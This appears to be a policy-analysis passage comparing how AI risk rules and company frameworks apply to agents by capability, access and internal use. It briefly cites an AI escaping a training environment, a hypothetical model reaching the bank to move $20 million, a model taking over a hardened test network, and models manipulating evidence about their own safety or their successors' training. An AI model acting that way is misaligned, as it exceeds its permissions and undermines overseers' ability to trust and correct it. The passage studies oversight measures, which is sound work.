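Suppose a firm has two AI agents. One runs on a weak model and can pay suppliers up to $10,000 at a time without approval. The other runs on a strong model but can only read the firm's documents. The table shows which rules would restrict each agent or require someone to assess its risks.

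| Rule | Weak model with payment rights | Strong model with read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | No | Yes, if it reaches High or Critical |
| A limit on loss | No | Yes, if its loss is below the limit and monitoring is inadequate |
| Government guidance on agents | Yes, especially for payments | Yes, but with little left to restrict unless the documents are sensitive |
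| Anthropic's high-stakes threshold | No, because the possible harm is too small | Only if its work and access could enable catastrophic sabotage |
| EU code | Probably not | Probably, and its access would be part of the assessment |

If the weak model makes 200 payments a day and loses $5,000 on one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. Capability thresholds would not reduce this loss. Requiring a person to approve any payment over $500 would cut it to at most $100 a day, if the person catches the mistakes.

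Now suppose the strong model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of finding a route from the documents to the bank and moving $20 million. The expected loss is $200 a day, one-fifth of the weak model's before the approval rule, but the largest possible single loss is 2,000 times the weak model's. The firm has already made the strong model's access read-only, so an access rule may add little. A capability test could show that this restriction might not hold.

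A clerk might act on a mistake in the strong model's summary, as an employee at Meta acted on an agent's bad advice. Neither a hacking test nor a list of permissions would reveal this danger.

Besides having different triggers, the rules cover different harms and apply to different groups. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, so a $20 million theft from one firm would be far too small to count, while guidance on access covers ordinary losses as well. Capability rules apply to developers, who can test their models for dangerous abilities but can't see every customer's permissions. Access guidance applies to the firms using agents, which know what their agents can reach but have rarely tested the models for hacking. Each group has therefore concentrated on the risk it knows more about.

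### Models that only their developer uses

A developer that uses its own model internally knows both the model and the job, while outsiders may know very little about either. A new model often starts work inside the company before any customer can use it, so a rule that applies only on release does not cover this period.

A model's access can also be unusually sensitive. Anthropic's high-stakes threshold mainly covers models that are used extensively inside AI companies and could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, was less likely to lead to catastrophe through external use than through internal use. To the extent that employees and customers use the same models, this comparison holds capability fixed and varies position,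 though it is the company's judgment rather than a measurement.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that improves training code, because the agent needs to change that code to do its job, and the same access makes it dangerous. The company also doesn't want to avoid the capability, because it wants models that are good at AI research.

Developers have begun to extend their rules to internal use. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development. Its High threshold for hacking probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company deploys a model internally on a large scale, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments in 2025.

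Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed publicly. Its regular risk reports must also cover any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", a requirement that depends on the model's use rather than its test scores. Anthropic separately reviews models before deploying them internally, but outsiders may learn of the risk only after the model has been working for weeks. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than 18 hours to take over AISI's hardened network.

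Another problem is that a model may help produce the evidence about itself. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI capable of automating research might do much of the work behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the results. The August risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but it can't replace a check by someone independent of both the company and its models.

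In late 2026 the leaders of both companies proposed measures that would apply to models before release. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. A limit on loss would also apply before release, because developers can measure loss as soon as the first stage of training ends. However, the limit would not restrict what a permitted model could do with access to its successor's training code.

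Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, from happening without human oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

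Embedded evaluators could see an internal model's abilities, its permissions and the people who approve its actions. Testing the model alone can't show all of this. But this access doesn't let evaluators stop a deployment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that outside researchers would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a public or private review of any report. External reviewers conducting a full review can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer normally decide whether to go ahead.
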